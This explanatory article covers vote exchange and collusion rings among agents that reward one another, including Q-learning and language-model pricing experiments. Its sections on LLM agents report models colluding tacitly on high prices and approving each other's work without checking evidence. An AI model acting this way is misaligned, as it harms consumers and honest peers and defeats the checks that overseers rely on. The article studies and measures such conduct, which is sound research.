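# Reciprocal voting, vote trading and collusion rings among agents that reward one another

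## How paying agents by peer votes creates a reason to exchange votes

Many groups let their own members decide who has done well. Scientists review one another's papers, travellers and hosts rate each other on rental sites, and some developers now have language models grade one another's answers. A *peer reward* is a vote or grade that brings its recipient a payment, a score or a rank. For example, the partners in a firm might split the year's bonus by marking their colleagues' work. The agents can be people, companies, national juries or computer programs.

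Rewarding agents by peer votes takes few resources, and peers often know the work better than any outsider does. But it also gives each member a vote that all the others want. A member can vote for the best work or for whoever is likely to return the favour, and the tally doesn't show which. Members can start to exchange favours without anyone proposing it, and honest voters with similar tastes can produce the same pattern by accident. The open questions are when members come to favour each other without a spoken agreement, and how an observer could distinguish this from honest voters sharing the same opinion.

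### Terms

A *reward pool* is a fixed sum that agents share in proportion to the votes they receive, such as a bonus divided among partners. A *vote graph* is a network with an arrow from each voter to each agent it voted for. The Eurovision Song Contest, in which each country awards points to other countries' songs, produces a new vote graph every year.

*Reciprocal voting* means voting for an agent because it voted for you, whatever the quality of its work. For example, a baker might vote for a rival's cake at the village fair because the rival voted for hers last year. *Vote trading*, or logrolling, means exchanging support on two different proposals. A member of a tenants' committee might back bicycle racks she does not care about in return for support for the laundry room she wants.

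A *voting ring* is a group whose members favour one another's work regardless of its merit. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which runs Eurovision, suspected one in a 2022 semi-final. It named the juries of Azerbaijan, Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and San Marino in a statement reprinted by Wiwibloggs (2022). Four of the six juries had ranked the other five countries as their top five, according to a passage quoted in ESC Insight (2022).

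Collusion is *explicit* when the parties arrange it through messages or a stated agreement. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) describes an alleged case at the 2002 Winter Olympics. A French skating judge indicated that her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later recanted.

Collusion is *tacit* when each party keeps it up by reacting to what the others did before, with no agreement. The idea comes from the study of prices, where *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) uses it for firms that coordinate on higher profits without an explicit agreement. *Misconceptions about tacit collusion* (de Bijl) gives the example of two ice cream sellers on a beach who can read each other's price boards. Each can keep its price high for as long as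 the other does, without the two ever speaking. Competition law treats this very differently from a cartel meeting, but *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014) points out that the standard theory of repeated games does not distinguish between them. The theory is based on what each party gains by continuing to collude, which can be the same in both cases.

### Ten voters and a pool of 100

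In a hypothetical group of ten agents, all do equally good work and each must cast one vote for another agent. They share a pool of 100 points in proportion to the votes they receive, so each of the ten votes is worth 10 points. An honest agent has no reason to favor any colleague and picks among the other nine at random. If all ten vote this way, each expects 9 × 1/9 = 1 vote, or 10 points.

Suppose A and B always vote for each other while the other eight agents vote as before. A gets one certain vote from B and has a one-in-nine chance of a vote from each of the eight outsiders. That averages 1 + 8/9 votes, or about 18.9 points. An outsider can get votes only from the seven other outsiders, which averages 7/9 of a vote, or about 7.8 points. A and B have each nearly doubled their pay, and the increase comes out of the other eight agents' pay.

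The outsiders can do the same, of course.

| Pairs that exchange votes | Points for each agent in a pair | Points for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | – |

Every time two outsiders pair up, each gains 8.9 points. Once all ten agents have paired up, everyone is back at 10 points, the same as under honest voting. The votes no longer reflect quality, so an agent that began to do much better work would not be paid more.

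The pool is easy to exploit because voting for a peer doesn't reduce the voter's own share. A must vote for somebody, and A's share depends only on the votes that A receives. Carvalho and Larson (2010), in *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, analysed a family of schemes that includes this one. Each agent divides a fixed number of points among its peers and earns in proportion to the points it gets. They proved that no agent can raise its own share by misreporting. Misreporting cannot lower its share either, so the agent has no reason to tell the truth, and they call the scheme "extremely susceptible to collusions". Their definition of collusion requires a side-payment from the agent that benefits to the agent that lies. A returned vote can serve as that payment, so no money is needed.

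Carvalho and Larson also propose a remedy that pays agents partly for predicting how the group will rate each colleague. They prove that it resists collusion if the weight on accurate prediction exceeds M(n − 1)/2, where M is the top grade and n the number of agents. With ten agents, this means that less than a tenth of the largest possible payment depends on how well peers rate the agent, so the scheme resists favouritism largely because peers' ratings have little effect on pay. *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment* (2014) also rewards accurate graders, and it gives their grades more weight. Because it favours consensus, it best suits questions with objective answers.

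If agents can withhold votes or choose marks freely, they have a different incentive, which is to support others less. An agent with two of the ten votes earns 20 points, but if it could withhold its own vote, it would have two of nine and earn 22.2. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) describes the general case, in which an agent gives everyone else a low mark to look good by comparison. Under such rules, an agent that favours a partner reduces its own reward.

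### When a favour has a price

Let c be what a voter loses by favouring its partner over an honest choice, and b what the partner gains. This loss might be a fine for a careless vote, a risk to the voter's reputation or part of its own share. Game theorists call this the *donation game*. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) notes that in a single round, the game's only equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player gains by changing its own strategy alone) is for neither player to give.

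Repetition changes that. Suppose A and B exchange favours every round, and each will stop for good the first time the other fails to deliver. Let the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that an agent puts on next round's points relative to this round's. It can also stand for the chance that the two will meet again. Keeping up the exchange is worth b − c now, δ(b − c) next round, and so on, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − δ). Taking a favour and returning nothing brings b once and then zero for ever. The exchange lasts if

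(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to **δ ≥ c/b**.

In the ten-agent pool, a guaranteed vote is worth 8.9 points more than a one-in-nine chance of one, so b = 8.9. If the organiser spot-checks votes and the fines average 3 points per unearned vote, exchange can last whenever δ is at least 0.34. With no fine, the threshold is zero, and any concern for the next round is enough. The exchange stops benefiting the pair only when the average fine reaches 8.9 points. At that point c = b and, according to *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), no strategy can make giving a best reply, however long its memory.

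Most research on this game treats giving as the good outcome and looks for ways to encourage it. In a reward pool, the organiser wants to eliminate what the literature calls cooperation, and the "defector" is the honest voter. A known last round would ordinarily help the organiser, provided that giving a vote leaves the giver worse off. No agent then has a reason to give in the last round, so none has a reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. Where votes are compulsory and an agent loses nothing by giving one, it is indifferent in the last round and may go on voting for its partner out of habit.

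The threshold marks where exchange can last, but it does not imply that exchange will arise, because the repeated game has many other equilibria, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) points out for the donation game. Honest voting is one, since if nine agents vote on quality whatever happened last round, the tenth gets nothing in return for its vote and has no reason to vote dishonestly. Patient agents could also exchange votes every second round, or form a ring of three in which A votes for B, B for C and C for A. Each member of the ring expects 17.8 points, although none ever votes for the agent that voted for it. Ten agents can also split into pairs in 945 different ways, all with the same payoff, and the threshold does not determine which equilibrium they reach. For agents that learn, the conditions for exchange are also stricter than the formula suggests, since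 in the evolutionary models high levels of giving emerge only above a benefit-to-cost ratio that depends on how much the players remember.

### How much mutual voting is innocent?

Even honest agents sometimes vote for each other. The *honest baseline* is the amount of mutual voting expected from shared interests, real quality and chance alone. A sound accusation of collusion depends on an accurate estimate of this baseline.

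Some votes are returned by chance. If each vote is drawn as an arrow from voter to recipient, the density of arrows, a, is the share of possible arrows that exist. Garlaschelli and Loffredo's *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks* shows that in a random network, the probability that an arrow is returned equals a. Ten agents with one vote each draw 10 of 90 possible arrows, so a = 1/9. The paper corrects the observed share of returned arrows, r, for that density with the formula ρ = (r − a)/(1 − a). A value of 0 means that arrows are returned as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that every arrow is returned. If two of the ten agents vote for each other and the rest vote at random, ρ averages about 0.18.

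If two agents vote for each other in a single round, that is weak evidence that they are trading votes, because about 47% of entirely honest rounds contain at least one such pair by chance. Repeated mutual votes are much stronger evidence. Under honest voting, the chance that any of the 45 possible pairs vote for each other in three consecutive rounds, starting from a given round, is about 1 in 12,000.

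Differences in quality can raise the score without collusion. If every agent knows the ranking and honestly votes for the best agent other than itself, the top two always vote for each other. Ordinary social ties also raise the score. Garlaschelli and Loffredo measured 133 real networks and found none that matched chance; one university's e-mail traffic scored 0.19, about the same as the pool with its colluding pair. *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024) criticises the random-graph benchmark as too simple. A score above zero shows that something links the voters, but that could be friendship or talent rather than collusion.

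A better baseline comes from voters who judged the same work and had no part in the suspected exchange. The EBU had one in 2022, when the juries of the 15 other countries ranked five of the six suspect countries outside the top eight, according to the statement carried by ESCToday. ESC Insight lists the EBU's five criteria for irregular votes, which include deviation from other juries, recurring patterns and a notable benefit to certain countries. A vote had to meet two of the five to count as irregular. Disagreement with uninvolved voters is stronger evidence than a count of returned votes, but it still does not establish whether anyone made a deal.

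### Four routes to the same pattern

An agreement is the most obvious source of mutual favour, and often the easiest to prove if the messages have been kept. *Sticky Collusion* (2026), a study of language-model agents that approve each other's work, counts an agreement only if both agents promise approval, or if one proposes a rule and the other explicitly accepts it.

*Learned reaction to past votes* does not require agents to exchange messages. An agent notices that its pay rises after it votes for B, so it votes for B again. Pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices in the same way.

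*Shared taste or common origin* can produce votes that look like an exchange when there is none, as Eurovision shows. In *The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?*, Ginsburgh and Noury (2008) used the contests of 1975 to 2003 to test whether country A gives more points to B if B gave more to A at the previous contest, holding constant how highly other countries rated B. They found a very small effect, with each extra point received associated with 0.026 of a point returned. When they added measures of how far apart the two countries are in language and culture, the figure fell to 0.014 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The Dutch and the Belgians, for example, probably favour each other because they like similar songs. However, neighbours may also be the most likely to strike deals, in which case controlling for closeness would hide some real trading.

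A *common incentive* can also reward each agent separately for approving the other's work. In the game behind *PROVE* (2026), two language-model agents must check the evidence for each other's work before they accept it. The partner's work is usually right, so an agent that rejects it for lack of evidence is usually told it was wrong. Each agent learns to approve work without reading it, and would do so even if the other never approved its work in return. This incentive gets stronger as the partners become more accurate.

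A vote graph alone will rarely separate these explanations. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that similarity between linked people and influence between them cannot be separated in data of this kind unless the analyst makes strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that linked people also tend to share an environment, which is the same problem as common incentives. Changing the rules and observing the effect helps more than studying the graph alone.

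| Route | If votes become secret | If partners change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Weakens, since a party can break it unseen; talk or trust may save it | Stops until the new partners make a deal |
| Learned reaction | Fades, since agents cannot see whom to repay | Has to form again, quickly if agents repay favours by habit |
| Shared taste or origin | Stays | Depends on whether the new partners are alike |
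| Common incentive | Stays | Stays, even between strangers |

But secrecy is rarely complete. In the ten-agent pool, an agent whose partner betrays it under a secret ballot will receive no votes 39% of the time, and so learn of the betrayal. Communication also helps colluders. In a model where firms cannot see their rivals' prices or sales, Awaya and Krishna find conditions under which firms can earn close to monopoly profits only if they talk. Hidden votes should therefore hurt tacit exchange more than explicit deals.

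The evidence from people is mixed. In *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) had 219 participants vote in committees of three without communicating. Each committee voted on three bills in turn, so members could return earlier favours. Each bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. Of those who stood to lose from the first bill, 67% supported it when members could see who had voted for what, compared with 35% under a secret ballot. Secrecy cut the favours by about half, as the learned-reaction route predicts, but the remaining favours must have some other source, such as generosity, error or a vague hope that the group would return them.

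After the 2002 scandal, figure skating's governing body stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark, on the theory that judges could then break their deals without being caught. Zitzewitz found that the advantage skaters gained from having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20% after the change, though the increase was not statistically significant. Panels were also enlarged at the same time, which should have reduced the advantage. His measure doesn't separate vote trading from judges' own national bias, so secrecy may have reduced trading while increasing bias by removing outside scrutiny.

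Fischbacher and Schudy reshuffled their committees at random before each of the 12 periods, which ruled out lasting partnerships. Members still exchanged favours because they could repay one within the same period, on the next bill. Reputation can also sustain favours between changing partners. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents pass on gossip about who gave and who did not, so an agent can be rewarded for a favour by one it never helped. The condition there is again a discount factor of at least c/b. Rotating partners therefore breaks up learned exchange only if new partners cannot find out how an agent behaved before.

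## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The closest studies of how pricing algorithms learn to react to each other's prices use simulated markets, where researchers can build both sellers, record every price and rerun the same market with one detail changed. Each seller gains by undercutting the other, but both earn less once prices fall.

### How Q-learning works

*Q-learning* is a method for learning through trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it to set prices for two competing sellers. In every period, the sellers each pick one of 15 prices simultaneously. Each seller sees only its own profit and the *state*, which is the two prices from the previous period.

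There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. For each one the program stores 15 numbers, one for every price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 numbers in all. Each number is a *Q-value*, an estimate of the total profit from charging that price now and pricing as well as possible afterwards, with later profits discounted. A period then runs as follows:

1. The program looks up the 15 Q-values for last period's prices.
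2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε it picks a price at random.
3. It collects a profit π and observes the new pair of prices, s′.
4. It updates the one Q-value it has just used, for state s and price p:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

The learning rate α is how far one new experience shifts the old estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Calvano and colleagues looked most closely at the case where α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The sellers first choose every price at random, then gradually stop experimenting. They still pick a random price about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

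Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 for a product that costs 1 to make. Each earns about 0.322 a period, so staying at that price forever is worth 0.322/(1 − 0.95), or 6.44. A seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns about 0.35 in that period. If the Q-value of the cut in its table is 6.50, the cut looks better. But suppose the rival then lowers its price, and the best Q-value in the new state is only 6.20. The update reduces the value of the cut to 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.20), or 6.46. A second such experience reduces it to 6.43, below 6.44, and from then on the program stays at 1.78. The update rule contains no instruction to cooperate and treats the rival's price as one more feature of the market.

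### The 2020 simulations

In the simulated market, customers can buy either seller's product or neither, and they move gradually towards the cheaper one. If each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues measure where the sellers end up between these two points with the *profit gain*:

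Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πN the competitive profit and πM the monopoly profit. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn the monopoly profit.

The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% throughout, and 85% in the main case. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level but seldom reached the monopoly level.

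High prices largely disappeared when the sellers had no means or no reason to react to each other. Sellers with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. When sellers were impatient (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 of those 16 points. Patience matters here much as it does in the c/b threshold for exchanging favours. Adding sellers also reduced the profit gain, but slowly, to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

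To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained sellers to undercut the other for a single period. Both then resumed following their own tables. The rival lowered its price in the next period, and both prices usually returned to their old levels within five to seven periods. When the starting price was 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut. The cut reduced the forced seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions. After a small cut, both prices fell by more than the cut itself. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be odd in a system merely drifting back to its resting point.

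### Punishment, or a failure to find something better?

Calvano and colleagues use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which high prices count as collusion only if sellers reward each other for keeping them and punish each other for departing from them. The forced price cut is therefore the study's main evidence.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 trained pairs and got the same result, with the one-period cut unprofitable in 92% of them. They then forced one seller to raise its price instead. In 960 pairs the rival lowered its price, as it had after a cut. That response is strange if its purpose is to discourage undercutting, although the researchers accept that a punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual price. In 914 pairs, the sellers' tables led back to the same prices from all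 225 states, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

They also calculated the best plan against each trained rival, allowing plans that depart from the usual price for many periods. The best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. An effective punishment would have made every such departure unprofitable. On this account, prices stay high because the sellers stopped experimenting before they found a more profitable plan.

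Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions were in equilibrium and that the average seller gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this check covered only single price changes, after which the seller returned to its old rules. Different training also explains part of the gap. When they trained five pairs until the sellers' behaviour was stable, as in the 2020 study, the best plan gained 10.4%. The sample is small, but the gain is still far above 0.2%.

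The two findings are compatible. A Q-learning program experiments mostly with one-period price changes, and the rival's reaction makes those unprofitable. That can be enough to keep the program at a high price, even though a seller able to plan ahead would abandon that price.

Other programs reach high prices with no ability to punish. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes work by Hansen and co-authors in which sellers end up testing prices in step with each other. If both test high prices at the same time, each records good profits at those prices and may never learn that undercutting alone would pay more. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that sellers using Q-learning can keep prices high without any reward or punishment under some conditions, while under others they respond to departures with lasting punishment.

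### New rivals and long training

The sellers seem to have learned to collude mainly with the partners they trained with, not with sellers in general. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The sellers were still updating their tables, and they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a similar test with learning switched off. Profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with their larger set of sellers, the excess over the competitive price shrank by 80%. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to *overfitting*, meaning that each program had adapted to the quirks of one rival. Two pairs can settle on the same high price but react differently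 to a price cut, so a seller from one pair cannot coordinate with a seller from the other.

When each seller's program could see only its own last price, it had to learn a simpler rule. In some markets, that rule kept prices high even against rivals it had not trained with. Firms might therefore collude by agreeing on how to design their programs, even if each firm trains its own in private.

Long training is another obstacle to collusion in real markets. In a typical setting, the sellers needed about 850,000 periods to reach stable behavior, which is about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues point out that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs in simulation before using them. But a program trained in simulation then faces a rival it has not trained against. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argued that learning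 programs would face many problems in real markets that they avoid in simple simulated ones. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for the effect in a real market, petrol stations in Germany. Keppo, Li and colleagues report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that the study found pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

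If the software had only forecast demand better, it should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. The pattern therefore suggests that the programs affected each other, but it does not show how. They may have learned to react to each other, or both stations may have bought the same product with the same built-in rule. Pump price records cannot settle this because they show only what stations charged, not how each would have responded to a rival's price cut.

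### Language models as sellers

A language model can start setting prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each of two sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each period, the model received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself the period before. The researchers prompted it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was also a computer program.

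The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, running each 21 times for 300 periods. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other included the statement that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to those of a monopolist. When asked, models given the first prompt also correctly answered that a lower price sells more.

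Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the models' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, which may account for some of the change but does not easily explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

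The evidence of punishment in the prices is weaker. With the first prompt, a model lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its rival's price had fallen in the previous period, compared with 0.02 with the second prompt. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but an ordinary competitor also lowers its price when its rival does. In this market, as the rival's price falls from 1.78 to 1.47, the price that would earn a firm the most in a single period falls by about 0.4 for every 1.00 the rival's price falls. A response of 0.10 is therefore not evidence of punishment on its own. Fish and colleagues found high prices again with the much newer GPT-5.2, so the high prices are not peculiar to an old model.

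Keppo and colleagues tested how easily this kind of collusion breaks down. They ran most of their experiments on a small open model from DeepSeek and repeated some with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the prompt, they told each seller how much weight to put on future profits. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive price of 1.47.

| Sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
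| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the present | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Patient model against a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | +2% | – |
| Patient model against a Q-learning program that is still learning | +8% | – |
| Larger model against smaller model, both patient | +21% | – |
| Both patient, with an instruction to avoid collusion | – | −29% |

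Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Hiding the rival's prices from one seller reduced the increase over the competitive price by about 15 percentage points with both models. The GPT-5-mini sellers still charged 42% more than the competitive price, so relying on secrecy alone would be risky.

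High prices do not always bring sellers high profits. According to the paper's demand formula, the two DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of about 91%. The GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and lost so many customers that their profit gain was only about 14%. That looks more like a misjudgement of the market than effective collusion. Sellers instructed to avoid collusion set prices barely above cost.

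Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks up as the number of sellers grows, though prices were still above the competitive level with five sellers. The DeepSeek sellers charged 2.00 in groups of three, 1.63 in groups of four and 1.51 in groups of five. The last price is only 3% above 1.47, but 1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 for three, four and five sellers, so the prices charged were 46%, 23% and 15% too high.

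### One seller who does not play along

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines what happens to high prices if one seller stops using a pricing program and sets its prices by hand. In the model, N sellers have no costs and offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1. The seller with the lowest price makes the whole sale. The programs begin in an equilibrium that can keep the price as high as 1.

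One seller then switches to a *no-regret* strategy, which over many rounds earns, on average, at least about as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rivals set. Simple trial and error can achieve this. Collina and colleagues prove that if the seller's profit before the switch was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N, where N is the number of sellers. This upper bound is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred.

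The argument is simplest for a seller that had an equal share of the market. Let u be its average profit after the switch. If it had always charged some fixed price p, it would have made a sale in every round in which all its rivals charged more than p. Because it has no regret, those rounds make up at most a fraction u/p of the total. Integrating this bound over p from 0 to 1 shows that the average price is at most u(1 + ln(1/u)). The seller also cannot earn more after the switch than before, because the original arrangement was an equilibrium. Its equal share was worth at most 1/N, and substituting u = 1/N gives the result.

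If several sellers switch, the price falls even faster. With M of them, the limit is M/e^(M−1) regardless of what they earned before. For five sellers, that is about 0.09.

With only two sellers, the limit for a single switch is 0.85, which offers customers little protection. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can persist when one of two sellers uses a no-regret strategy. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), competitive prices require both sellers to pass a stricter version of the no-regret test. Collina and colleagues also show that prices can stay high in a market of any size if the remaining programs detect the switch and adapt to it. Their result for a single seller assumes that the program had been earning at least as much as the no-regret strategy would, which may not be true of a program that stopped experimenting too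 early.

### From prices to votes

None of these experiments involved votes, so what they imply for voting is an inference from the pricing results.

Large groups should offer less protection against vote trading than against high prices. A seller that cuts its price takes customers from every rival, so it cannot punish only the one that undercut it. This is one reason to expect collusion to be harder in larger markets. With votes, an agent can stop rewarding a partner that let it down and still reward everyone else, so two agents can trade votes inside a large group without the others' cooperation. In the ten-agent pool, each member of a pair gains 8.9 points whether or not the other eight agents have paired up.

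Sellers that meet in more than one market can direct favours to each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two language-model sellers each decided how much of two products to supply. They tended to take one product each, and a seller that had left a market did not return, although returning would have brought a quick profit. Each seller could usually make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, which is an innocent reason to specialise. But in the main set-up, ordinary competition would still have left the higher-cost seller with over a third of each market, and the sellers divided the products even when their costs were almost equal. This arrangement resembles vote trading because each seller gives up one product and gets the other in return.

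The remedy that Collina and colleagues study does not work against vote trading. A seller that undercuts the rest takes their customers, so it can bring down prices for the whole market, but an honest voter takes nothing from a pair that trades votes. The eight honest agents in the pool did not stop A and B, and ended up with less.

Vote exchange may be harder than price collusion for a learning program to discover, but easier to sustain. Two sellers that happen to test high prices together earn more in that same period. A vote for B brings A nothing until B responds, so A can learn to exchange votes only if B already reacts to how A votes. Once the exchange exists, agents have less reason to leave it. A seller that undercuts its rival gains immediately, whereas an agent that must vote for somebody gains nothing in that round by dropping its partner.

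The pricing results only partly support the idea that a secret ballot weakens learned vote trading by hiding whom to repay or punish. Sellers with no memory of past prices made only modest gains. But the sellers that saw only their own last price sometimes kept prices high, as did GPT-5-mini when one seller could not see the other's prices. Habits that do not depend on watching a partner could likewise survive a secret ballot. Giving an agent a new partner should disrupt what it learned about the old one, though language models may bring the same habits to each new partner.

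In the ten-agent pool, an agent could sometimes detect a betrayal even under a secret ballot, because it received no votes. An agent that normally receives fifty votes would learn almost nothing from one missing vote. Secrecy should therefore work best where each agent receives many votes and sees only the total.

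## Vote trading in committees

Members of a committee vote on proposals rather than on one another, so a member can return a favour by backing a proposal she would otherwise oppose. Casella and Macé (2020) reviewed the research since the 1960s in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and found that economists still had no clear answer.

### A trade between two voters

Suppose three voters decide on proposals A and B by majority vote. The table shows what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0 to everyone.

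| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +5 | −1 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | +5 |
| Voter 3 | −x | −x |

If all three vote for what they want, each proposal gets one vote and fails. But if voter 1 supports B in return for voter 2's support for A, both pass by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 gain 4 each, and voter 3 loses 2x. The total changes by 8 − 2x, which is +2 when x = 3 and −4 when x = 6. The traders gain 4 each in both cases, so they have the same reason to trade whether the deal raises or lowers the total.

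Each trader would do even better by breaking the deal. If voter 2 supports A but voter 1 then votes against B, only A passes. Voter 1 gets 5 instead of 4, and voter 2 loses 1. A voter who supports the other's proposal loses 1 and gives the other 5, so this is the donation game with c = 1 and b = 5. If the same choice keeps coming up, the deal can last whenever δ is at least 0.2.

### Two views of vote trading

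The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the optimistic case for vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Majority rule gives a mild objection the same weight as a strong wish. By trading, a voter can give up influence where she cares little and gain it where she cares a lot. When x = 3, voters trade in this way and the group gains.

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied that trades also impose costs on voters who take no part in them. They concluded that occasional trading is probably good for the group but that systematic trading can leave everyone worse off. Casella and Macé reproduce their example, in which three voters decide on six proposals:

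| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Two voters favour each proposal, so without trading all six pass and everyone gets 2. But each pair of voters can gain by defeating two proposals together. Voter 2 hates Y and only mildly likes X, while voter 3 hates X and only mildly likes Y. If each opposes the proposal the other hates, both fail.

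| After a trade between | Proposals that now fail | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 | X, Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 | W, Z as well | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 | T, V as well | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every trade, the two traders gain 2 points each and the third voter loses 6. Each voter trades twice and is left out once, and so ends up 2 points worse off. Refusing to trade does not protect a voter. If voter 1 had stayed out, the first trade would still have left her with −4. Honest voters in the ten-agent pool have the same problem once others start to pair up.

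The two views differ over how much trades harm the people left out. Suppose a committee faces three pairs of proposals like A and B, and each voter is left out of one trade. Everyone then ends up with 4 + 4 − 2x, a gain of 2 when x = 3 and a loss of 4 when x = 6. Trading can therefore help everyone or hurt everyone, and it is impossible to tell which from the traders' gains alone.

### Does the trading ever stop?

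One trade can make another attractive, so a committee might in principle keep trading forever. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, treat votes as paper ballots, each marked with the proposal it applies to. A trade moves ballots between two or more voters and must leave all of them strictly better off if the committee votes immediately afterwards, so it must change the result on at least one proposal. The new owner keeps the ballot, so no one can break a deal. Voters ignore the possible effects of later trades.

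Trading between pairs stops because voters run out of ways to improve their holdings. A voter's *score* is the number of ballots she holds on each proposal multiplied by how much she cares about it, added up across proposals. In the first example, voter 1 starts with a score of 5 + 1 = 6. When she swaps her B ballot for voter 2's A ballot, it rises to 2 × 5 = 10. Even with every ballot in the committee, she could only reach 18. When pairs swap single ballots that each decide a result, every trade raises both traders' scores, so the number of trades is limited. Casella and Palfrey prove that pairwise trading always stops if voters trade only ballots that affect the result.

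When more than two voters can trade together, their trades can cycle. After the three trades in the Riker and Brams example, all three voters would gain by undoing them, and they could then start again. But Casella and Palfrey prove that there is always some sequence of trades that leads to a *stable* allocation, from which no group can gain by trading further. If every profitable trade has some chance of happening next, the committee is certain to reach a stable allocation eventually.

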